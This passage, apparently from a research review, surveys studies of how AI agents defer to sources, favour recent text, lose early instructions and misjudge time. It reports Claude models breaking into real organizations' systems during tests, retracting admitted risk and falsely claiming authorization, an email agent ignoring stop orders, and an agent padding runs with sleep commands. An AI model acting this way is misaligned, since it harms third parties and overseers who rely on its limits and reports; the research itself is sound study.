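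*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Suppose *v* is (0.6, 0.8) and *h* is (5, 5), using two numbers instead of thousands. The product *h* · *v* is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8, or 7. We subtract 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6), from *h*, which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The result has no part along *v*, and the part at right angles to *v* is unchanged. The researchers make this change while the model is running, so the prompt and weights stay the same.

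If deference to sources and agreement with users were one habit, removing either direction should weaken both about equally. The table shows how the rate of agreement with a wrong answer changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Agreement with a wrong source | Agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 | −17 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
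| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |
| OLMo-2 | Source | −66 | −47 |
| OLMo-2 | User | −2 | 0 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the user direction or the source direction mainly affected the kind of agreement each removal targeted. The separation was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. But removing OLMo-3.1's user direction did not change its deference to sources. This last result matters most for safety because it suggests that a developer could suppress agreement with users and leave a model just as likely to accept a false "verified" page.

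As a control, Kumar and Chopra also removed a direction that separates the model's normal assistant persona from other characters it can play. This changed almost nothing in the first three models, so their deference doesn't seem to be a side effect of acting as a helpful assistant. But in OLMo-2, it reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 points, as much as removing the source direction did. They therefore leave OLMo-2 out of their causal claim.

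The separation is surprising because the source and user directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.995. At 0.995, removing one direction leaves only about a tenth of the other's length. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder represents who endorsed it. They did not isolate these two parts, so this is only a possible explanation.

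A second experiment supports it. Without changing the prompt's text, the researchers took the difference between the source and user activations, subtracted the part the two had in common, and added the remainder to the activations for the words that named the speaker. Pushing these activations from "source" toward "user" made three models agree less with the wrong answer and closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two speakers. Pushing them the other way made the models agree more. The effect appeared with three wordings, and whether the claim came before or after the question.

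### Can removal serve as a repair?

As a possible repair, Kumar and Chopra removed a broader authority direction, calculated from both right and wrong notes. In Qwen3.5, this reduced agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%. The reductions were smaller in GPT-OSS (60% to 44%), OLMo-3.1 (83% to 64%) and OLMo-2 (83% to 53%).

It hardly worked on Gemma-4, where agreement fell only from 59% to 56%. Gemma-4 readily follows wrong notes, but the direction the researchers found seems to track whether a note is present rather than whether the model will follow it. So a direction that can be read from a model's activity doesn't necessarily control its behavior.

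Some of the successes are also only partial. After the removal, OLMo-3.1 answered one question by saying that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added a tag with the correct year, 1961. The scoring program counted this as a recovered answer, although a user would have read the wrong year first.

Kumar and Chopra tested the altered models for loss of accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. They detected no loss in any model, but with so few questions, the confidence intervals allow for losses of roughly 6 to 14 points. These tests also contain no sources, so a model that ignored all outside information could pass them. The researchers did not measure whether the altered models still benefited from correct notes. They say a follow-up should measure both how well models reject false claims and how well they use correct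 evidence, since the aim is not to make agents ignore their sources.

### Experts against other models

The source in those experiments was anonymous. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, tested whether it matters if an answer is attributed to experts, friends or other language models. They gave four models yes-or-no questions from three data sets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt also attributed a single answer to all of the respondents, who numbered one, three, five or nine. For each question, a random draw made that answer right or wrong with equal probability, whatever the label, so answers attributed to experts were no more accurate than the others.

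The models nevertheless followed the experts much more often. With nine respondents who were all wrong, the models gave the wrong answer at these rates:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same influence as other models. On the reading questions, the four models were wrong 10% to 12% of the time with no respondents. Nine language models as respondents raised that error rate by only about 5 points, while nine experts raised it by about 25. The moral questions are harder to interpret because "wrong" there means disagreeing with the data set's label.

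In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they moved toward a human expert's answer 91% of the time on reading questions and 95% on reasoning questions. When the person was a friend, they favored the language model's answer more often than not.

For Llama 3.3, Bajaj and Tiganj could also see the probabilities behind its answers to the reading questions. When nine experts contradicted the correct answer, its log-odds shifted by 7.97 on average, equivalent to evidence of about 2,900 to 1. When nine language models did so, the shift was 3.70, or about 40 to 1. Nine independent judges who agreed would provide evidence as strong as the experts' if each were right 71% of the time, which is a modest estimate of expert accuracy. A model that sees each question separately also has no way to learn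 that the experimenters have made the "expert" label worthless.

The models rely heavily on the word "experts". This can be reasonable, because in most human writing nine experts who agree are a better guide than nine friends. But these nine experts did not exist, and Llama 3.3 gave them roughly the weight that nine real, independent experts would deserve.

### When the developer is wrong about the world

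What an agent should do is less clear when the authority is its own developer. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked a model to attack a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts thus carried both kinds of authority, since they gave the models instructions and also described their environment, and that description was false.

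Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) essentially blamed deference. It argued that the models had "arguably reasonably" believed the statement about the internet and treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Such exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realism would be weak evidence that it was real. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

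In September, Anthropic revised this view in a longer assessment. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The assessment describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The other is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

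A model might discount signs that its targets are real for at least three reasons. It might be deferring to the prompt, a habit it could have learned from text in which the person who sets a task knows the facts. It might have learned during training on simulated tasks that odd surroundings are usually fake. Or it might not care enough whether the targets are real. If either of the first two explanations is right, convincing the model that a target is real should stop it, whereas a model that doesn't care enough would admit that the target may be real and carry on.

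Deference to the prompt excuses an agent only up to a point, because enough evidence should outweigh it. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that the prompt is right, and each sign of a real network is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would provide evidence of 128 to 1, which outweighs the starting odds of 99 to 1. The signs in these incidents weren't independent, since one very good replica would explain them all, but the runs lasted for hours and produced many of them.

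The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool output from that run to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier context, and they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 clearly said the system was real after only 1 in 100 of its actions. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the fresh copies were asked directly and had not spent hours under a prompt that ruled out internet access. Even an unbiased agent that trusted the prompt would read the same outputs differently.

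Replays of the run provide better evidence. Anthropic restarted it from points shortly before a harmful step and added signs that the network was real. At one such point, the signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the step in about 45% of replays with or without them. We would expect this if the model was reckless. However, it could say the target might be real while thinking that unlikely. When Anthropic asked in similar replays whether real people or systems could be affected, the added signs raised the share of yes answers only from 10% to 17%, a difference well within the margin of error.

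A direct statement worked much better. When Anthropic added one line to a tool's output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic finds it concerning that only unambiguous evidence stopped the model. Deference may partly explain the result, because the added line was itself only an assertion. Mythos 5 had discounted indirect signs for hours but accepted this statement, much as the models in Kumar and Chopra's tests accepted a note.

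Deference to the prompt can't explain how Mythos 5 handled its own doubts. An agent that sincerely trusted the prompt but thought there was a 5% chance it was attacking a stranger would still have a strong reason to pause. In some replays, Mythos 5 admitted a small chance of real harm, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it took that back and said there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

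Claude Opus 4.7 differed in recognizing that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's site and the name nearly matched the fictional target's. Its mistake was about whether it was authorized to act. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed its behavior. It acted against the company in 69% of replays before seeing that evidence and 67% after. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 said it had authorization in 75% of its answers, but when asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that nobody had.

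An internal research model came closest to making an honest mistake. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and eventually stopped when it recognized a real company. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped if Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real. In another replay, Anthropic offered it a way to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it always quit within four turns of losing its original target. Some of the persistence may therefore come from having no approved way to give up. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work.

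There is some evidence that the models learned to assume they were in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias models toward thinking they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that a website or application was fake. It was right about that, so the cue was valid in training but failed on the open internet. If this habit caused the incident, it would be a clear case of mismatch. But the behavior became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, which we would not expect if training had rewarded it, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

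Such behavior doesn't require a false belief about internet access either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after the testers deliberately gave it access.

Anthropic's evidence best supports a combination of causes. The false prompt made it easy for the models to start attacking real systems, and biased reasoning and recklessness kept some of them going. Habits from simulated training may also have contributed. It remains unclear whether the models learned from human text to trust the prompt, because Anthropic looked for causes mainly in reinforcement learning. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, though it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

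Post-training can at least change the behavior. When training the final version of Mythos 5, Anthropic left out some tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and it now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did this only when they said the environment was fake. Because it was fake, it is hard to tell from such a test what they would do on a real network that they mistook for a simulation.

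## Recency: newer, later in the text and last said

An agent that prefers the latest information has to decide what "latest" means. It could mean the report of the most recent event, the most recently published report, the last report to enter the agent's context window, or the user's most recent instruction. The first three may be different reports, because reports aren't always published or added to the context in the order of the events they describe.

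Suppose a supplier bills a company $1,000 on March 1, corrects the bill to $900 on March 8, and corrects it again to $950 on March 15. On March 20, the supplier's website reissues the original bill with that day's date. The company's payment agent at first had instructions to pay in full, but its user has since told it to pay $800 and dispute the rest. The agent then opens the documents and happens to read the March 8 correction last.

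| Order | Last item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Second correction | $950 |
| When someone published it | Reissued copy of the original bill | $1,000 |
| Where it stands in the context | First correction | $900 |
| Which instruction came last | Pay part and dispute the rest | $800 |

The supplier is asking for $950, but the agent should pay $800. The agent should use the order of events to decide what to believe about the bill, and the order of instructions to decide what to do. A publication date or a position in the context is useful only as evidence of one of these orders.

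### Why newer is usually better

Readers of human text rarely have to tell these orders apart, because they usually agree. People report events after they happen, correct errors after making them, and add new messages to the end of a thread. A reader who trusts the last page of a file will usually be right, even without checking dates.

The last instruction also tends to be the one to follow, since people change their minds. But people rarely repeat rules that still apply. A manager who says "never email clients directly" on Monday and "send this to everyone on the list" on Thursday has probably not canceled Monday's rule, even if the list includes a client.

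For an agent, the order of texts in the context can more easily differ from the order in which they were written. A search tool may sort pages by relevance, and the harness adds them to the context in the order they arrive. Dates can mislead too, because anyone who runs a website can easily change the date on a page. An old document can also still be the right one. A safety standard from 1998 applies until the body that issued it replaces it, even if many newer blog posts discuss the subject. In law, the older text can be right even after it has been replaced. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on questions about statutes as they stood before an amendment, where the current wording gives the wrong answer.

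### Identical passages with artificial dates

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a date alone can change how models rank search results. For each of 129 queries, a conventional search program picked 100 passages, and a language model ranked them by relevance. The researchers then added a made-up publication date to each passage, leaving the text unchanged, and had the model rank them again. The passage in last place got January 1, 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the one in first place was dated 1926.

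The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average. Ranking by date alone would have reversed the list and made the top ten 90 years newer. Each year corresponds to one place in the ranking, so the passages in the new top ten had previously ranked about one to five places lower on average. The largest move by a single passage was 95 places.

In a second test, four of the seven models chose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked the models again.

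| Model | Top ten newer by (2021 queries) | Top ten newer by (2022 queries) | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 years | 2.2 years | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 years | 2.8 years | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.2 years | 3.0 years | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 years | 1.4 years | not tested |

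These figures probably overstate the preference for newer passages. The passages were dated in reverse order of rank, so the top ten started with the oldest dates, and any reshuffling, even a random one, would have made them newer. Adding any line of text to every passage and running the model again might cause some reshuffling. Fang and colleagues compared dated passages only with undated ones, so they could not separate this effect from a preference for newer dates. The reversed choices have the same problem, since a trivial change may reverse a model's choice when it rates two passages almost equally. Larger models may have done better partly because their rankings are more stable.

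Some reversals may not be mistakes. When two passages are equally relevant, a newer date is a sensible tiebreaker if it reflects how current the content is. But Fang and colleagues cite research showing that most updates to web pages are minor, and even a corrected typo can reset the "last updated" line. They leave open whether the preference for newer dates comes from pretraining text.

### Does the effect persist in 2026?

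Two studies from October 2026 suggest that dates still influence models, though not always in favor of the newest.

In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that nearly all the misleading documents in two earlier benchmarks were older than the correct one, so a model could succeed by always picking the newest. They built a harder test with 144 questions. Some of its misleading pages are newer than the correct one but answer a slightly different question, such as which artist has won Album of the Year most often, when the question asks who has won it most often, artist or not. Others repeat outdated claims under new dates or contain invented claims.

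GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when its context contained only the correct pages. Accuracy fell to 64.6% with outdated pages added, and to 55.6% with a mix of outdated and off-target pages. When the researchers also added invented claims and claims with changed dates, it fell to 43.1%, or 34.0% if they hid the web addresses. So an agent that has only learned to pick the latest date can look good at handling old information.

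Hu and colleagues also swapped the timestamps of correct and outdated pages without changing the text, which lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. This shows reliance on dates, but not that the reliance is unreasonable, because the swap would mislead any reader who trusts dates. Swapping the names of reliable and unreliable websites lowered accuracy by 23.6 points, so the source mattered more than the date.

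The other study, *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026), found a date effect other than a preference for newer text. The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each labeled with its revision date and the date a tool had collected it. Only the revision date bears on which version is current. One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on July 16, 2025. The older version listed the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the newer one listed the Boston Bruins, the correct answer. The researchers labeled one version as collected on July 16 and the other on July 17, then swapped the collection dates.

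When the older version had the label that matched the question's date, accuracy fell by 38 to 51 points in five open-weight models. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. A model that chose the latest collection date would have done better after this swap, since the newer version now had the July 17 label. The models seem to have chosen a date like the one in the question. Telling them not to choose by collection date hardly helped.

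The results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 changed by at most 2.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Reasoning may partly explain this, because it reduced Qwen3.5's loss from 30 points to 11. But Nemotron-3-Nano, which also reasons before answering, lost 52 points. Neither study repeated the reranking test, so we don't know whether the strongest current models would still rank a passage higher because of its date.

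Position in the context seems to matter less than it used to. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that the tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second has almost disappeared in the 2026 language models it tested as judges. In the test by Hu and colleagues, the position of the correct document made no significant difference to GPT-5.4-mini.

Models don't favor newer material in every task. When they write citations for scientific papers, they choose older work than human authors do, according to *Citing Less Critically* (2026). The gap was usually largest for citations that draw a contrast with earlier work, where GPT-5.1's choices were 2.8 years older on average.

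An agent's answers may rely on newer pages partly because of its search tool. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared AI answer engines with Google and found that the engines cited newer pages. For questions about cars, the median age was 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 for Google. Either the model's preference for newer pages or the search tool's results could explain the difference. *Asking For An Old Friend* suggests the search tool matters, since models did significantly better on questions about more recent law only when they could search the web. An agent can therefore use the newest page without preferring it, if its search didn't return the older one.

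### How early instructions get lost

Simon Willison's weblog reproduces a post by Summer Yue about the agent OpenClaw. Yue asked it to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces the agent's history with a summary to free space in the context window. The summary left out Yue's instruction, and the agent began clearing out old email.

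The agent no longer had the early rule, so this was not a case of recent tool output outweighing it. The agent also carried on through three orders to stop, so it was not simply following whatever came last.

A model may fail to follow an early rule because the harness deletes the rule, because the model gives it less weight as the context grows, or because the model wrongly treats a later message as replacing it. Deletion is a memory limit, and the loss of weight may be one too. Only the mistaken replacement is a preference for newer information. We can tell these causes apart by restoring the rule, varying the amount of text after it, or keeping the length fixed and changing the later message's content.

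Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke it with the full history in view, but after the history was compacted into a summary, the models broke it in 30% of runs. In a check on five of the models, they never broke a rule that was still in the summary, but they broke 38% of those missing from it.

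Chen also tested length separately for one model, GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke that rule 60% of the time, and the violations stopped when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. This is strong evidence that deleting the rule caused the violations, although 5,900 tokens is short for an agent's history and Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries.

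Losing a rule mattered most when the model had no other reason to follow it. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only 6 points.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined stronger models on much longer jobs. In one, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Some models dropped many more rules than others.

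Salle and colleagues found that, in records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

There is some evidence that rules also weaken while they are still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models increasingly break prohibitions as a conversation goes on, but keep following instructions to do something. The paper suggests that the model pays less attention to distant text, but did not measure attention directly. The model may also be repeating its own earlier violations, which remain in the context.

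Studies of goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal, also suggest that agents copy patterns in the text they read. *Technical Report* (2025) found drift in all the agents it tested, over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens, and linked it to a growing tendency to continue such patterns. The more recent agents in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) mostly kept to their goal under pressure. However, they often drifted when they took over a history in which a weaker agent had already drifted, so what they read mattered more than how much time had passed since their instructions.

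There is less direct evidence that agents wrongly treat a later message as replacing an earlier one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes web agents that stop enforcing an early condition, such as "new only", as they turn to later subgoals, but it puts these failures in the same category as cases where the condition had dropped out of the context.

### Acting on stale information

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and rely on outdated information. A conversation looks the same to a model whether the user replies after a minute or a month, unless the harness adds the time.

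Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a data set called TicToc to test when agents check again. It contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings, from stock trading to planetary data. In each, the agent looks something up, and the user then asks a question that depends on it. The researchers made three versions with different gaps before that question, averaging three seconds, three minutes and three hours in fast-changing settings, and three minutes, three days and three months in slow-changing ones. At least five people judged whether the agent should use its tool again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement.

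The score is the average of two rates:

score = ½ × (share of "check again" cases where the agent checks + share of "just answer" cases where it answers)

An agent that always checks gets 100% on the cases that need a check and 0% on those that don't, so it scores 50% overall, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by checking more often whether or not a check was needed, so they didn't get much better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

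The models also checked more often in longer conversations, even when the gaps were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a sign of how old their information is. This shortcut would be reasonable in an ordinary chat, where more messages usually mean more time has passed, but it fails when a user returns after three months with a single question.

The timestamps were in the context, so forgetting doesn't explain these results. The models that reasoned in writing mentioned the timestamps in fewer than 4% of cases. Training on people's choices greatly improved five small models, even in settings the training had not covered, which suggests these models lacked a habit more than an ability. However, the 18 models are from 2025 or earlier.

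Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, found that newer models sometimes give outdated advice even when their written reasoning includes the fact that makes it outdated. In one scenario, a user has booked a medical checkup for May 6 and saved notes on how to prepare. On June 5, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening. Four of the five models nearly always checked the clock when the prompt didn't give the date. Yet in 116 of 346 answers, their written reasoning included that the appointment had passed, and the answer still told the user to prepare for it.

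DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 gave 111 of these answers, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave none. The notes included a plan to rest "tonight" and continue "tomorrow". Su and colleagues suggest that the models read these words as referring to the day of the new question. The mistake was no less common after a longer absence.

When the harness explicitly stated that the date had passed, the number of answers that treated the appointment as upcoming fell from 73 out of 123 to zero. But 54% of the answers in this condition used wording associated with a completed appointment, though the record didn't show whether the user had gone.

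## Human estimates of time and effort applied to machine work

Agents also have to estimate how long their own work will take. These estimates are an unusually direct test of whether a shortcut comes from human text, because the correct answer can differ greatly between agents and people. An agent may need only minutes for a programming job that takes a person days. A mistake about a museum's closing time is harder to trace, because the correct time is the same for both. Human writing is full of figures for how long people take, in project plans, invoices and complaints about late projects. An agent that borrows these figures should therefore overestimate how long its work will take, and the error is easy to measure by timing the agent.

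### Estimates before the work starts

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models how long each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed them on those tasks. The tasks ranged from a one-line program to an essay, and most took between 1 and 90 seconds.

GPT-5's estimates averaged 7.0 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's averaged 4.4 times. The paper's main finding, that models overestimate by four to seven times, is based on these two models. Two small open models tended to underestimate, with median estimates of 0.55 times the actual time for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. Neither model's estimates correlated significantly with the actual time.

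The small models may simply have run more slowly. When Garikaparthi asked the models afterward how long they had taken, OLMo3-7B estimated about 30 seconds for tasks that took 27, and GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8. OLMo3-7B's estimate would have been almost four times too long for GPT-4o. GPT-5's median overestimate also fell from 7.8 times at its lowest reasoning setting to 3.8 times at its highest, which Garikaparthi attributes to longer runs rather than better judgment.

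The models also had to pick which of two tasks would take them longer. They were nearly always right about randomly chosen pairs, so Garikaparthi built 26 harder ones, and accuracy fell to between 46% and 58%. In 11 of these pairs, the task that looked harder was quicker. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while an even simpler task about swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 chose correctly in only 2 of the 11.

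The harder-looking task in each pair called for a short, fixed answer, and the easier-looking one was open-ended. Difficulty is a good cue to how long a task will take a person, but a model's time depends largely on how much it writes. Random guessing should get about half of these pairs right, so a score well below half suggests that the model followed a misleading cue.

This is weak evidence, though. A model guessing at random would do as badly as GPT-5 about 3% of the time, but among four such models, the chance that at least one would do that badly is about 12%. The other three models scored close to half. Some of the pairs were also nearly tied.

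### Forecasting, looking back and keeping to a time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three newer models on longer work: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness. The 222 tasks come from 18 existing benchmarks and include science questions, office work, programming and AI research. The paper measured how well the models forecast how long a task will take, estimate afterward how long it took, and work for as long as the user asks.

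Each agent gave its forecast in minutes, and every task was run separately with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for each of the three models. The median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

To measure a typical miss, they divided the larger of the estimate and the actual time by the smaller for each task, then took the geometric mean over all tasks. Forecasts of 5 and 20 minutes for two 10-minute tasks each miss by a factor of 2, even though the geometric mean of the forecasts is 10 minutes, which shows no bias.

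| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average forecast relative to actual time | 1.3× | 3× | 1.4× |
| Typical miss when forecasting | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Typical miss looking back, without time cues | 2.6× | 5.4× | 2.6× |
| Typical miss when asked to work for a set time | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |

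People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Models could have learned from these estimates and still overestimate how long their own work will take. For example, a programmer might plan two days for a job that takes three, but an agent that repeats the two-day estimate is much too pessimistic if it can finish the job in an hour.

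Earlier models barely adjusted their forecasts to the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to predict how long they would take to rebuild various programs, and both usually answered about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so similar guesses were about four times too long. To separate bias from sensitivity, the researchers fitted the equation

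log(forecast) = α + β log(actual time)

A β of 1 means that a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, while a β of 0 means that every task gets the same forecast. Opus 4.8's β was 0.24, so a tenfold increase in actual time multiplied its forecast by only 1.7. For the three newer models on the full set of tasks, β was between 0.89 and 1.12. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because a science question is easier to distinguish from a day of research than one program is from another.

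Estimating how long finished work had taken was easy when the record contained timestamps or the running times of earlier commands. Sol's estimates were then typically off by a factor of only 1.07. That rose to 5.4 when the researchers removed these cues, and the other two models also got worse. However, the researchers removed the models' hidden reasoning at the same time. That reasoning is most of the work on a science question, and most of Sol's and Astra's error came from such questions.

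The researchers tested whether agents could keep to a requested time by asking them to work on each task for three different periods, with the longest usually 16 times the shortest. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long, Sol 5.0 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable usually overran the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest, mostly working for as long as the task needed. Running Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code changed these results only slightly, so most of the difference comes from the models.

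An agent can end a run on time without having worked the whole time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command to wait until the time was up.

### A missing clock or a borrowed figure

A language model has no internal clock. Perhaps that alone explains these errors, and human figures have nothing to do with them.

This works well for estimating how long past work took. In AgentTime, a tool that reported elapsed time made the answers almost exact. In Garikaparthi's tests, GPT-4o had no times to read, and it erred in both directions. It overestimated the time for short answers about fivefold, but when it worked as an agent, it estimated 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes.

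It does not explain why Fable failed to keep to a requested time, because every agent in that test could check a clock. Fable often did most of its thinking before it looked at the clock. In one Codex run with a requested time of 75 seconds, it thought for ten minutes, checked the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

A clock can't show how long a job will take before it starts. Not having a clock may explain why a model never learned its own speed, but it doesn't predict whether the model's estimates will be too long or too short. If the model bases its estimates on human figures, they should usually be too long, because agents are usually faster than people.

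In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied only whose time the models were asked to estimate. Fable 5's estimates were about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so the models don't just repeat human figures. But on short tasks, neither model estimated that it would be faster than a person, and *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a preliminary post about the project, reports that forecasts also overshot the most on these tasks. On long tasks, the models estimated that they would be about ten times faster than a person, and their forecasts were more accurate.

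We would expect this pattern if a model starts from a human figure and adjusts it too little. Forecasting in minutes may explain part of it, since a forecast of one minute is already three times too long for a question that takes 20 seconds to answer.

Models also don't overestimate all durations. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had a model estimate how long human engineers would have needed for work that Devin had finished. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74, on a logarithmic scale, between the model's estimates and those of the engineers who had used Devin. Before Cognition corrected for bias, the model's estimates were about half as long as the engineers', which may be partly because Cognition had told the model to be conservative. So models have a usable idea of how long people take,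 and they can't be overestimating their own time just because they tend to guess too long in general.

The two explanations are compatible. Without a clock, a model has little chance to learn how long its own work takes, so it relies on what it has read about people. This is one of the better cases for models taking shortcuts from human text, but it is not conclusive. Neither study compared the forecasts with measured human and machine times for the same tasks to see which they matched. The bias is also small in Fable 5.1 and Astra, perhaps because their training included records of agents at work, or because they now work long enough for human figures to be nearly right.

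### The cost of a wrong estimate

If an agent's forecasts were all three times too long, it would still rank its plans correctly from quickest to slowest, but it would go wrong when it compared a plan's benefit with the time it takes. Suppose a thorough repair takes 20 minutes and is worth 45 minutes of work to the user. An agent that forecasts an hour will reject the repair and choose a quick patch instead.

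There is little evidence on how often this happens. User-published copies of Claude Code's instructions suggest that Anthropic thought time estimates were unhelpful. One copy, *Claude Code System Prompt*, tells the model never to suggest timelines such as "2-3 weeks". Another, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, tells it not to estimate times for its own work or users' projects, and to let the user judge whether a task is too large. A model that follows such instructions could still base its plan on an estimate it doesn't mention.

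Wrong estimates can also spread between agents. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes records from AI Village, a project where several agents work together on computers. Agents that had seen another agent's time estimate gave estimates within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where they had not. In one case, an agent reported more than 80 minutes for work that had taken 74. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third repeated it.

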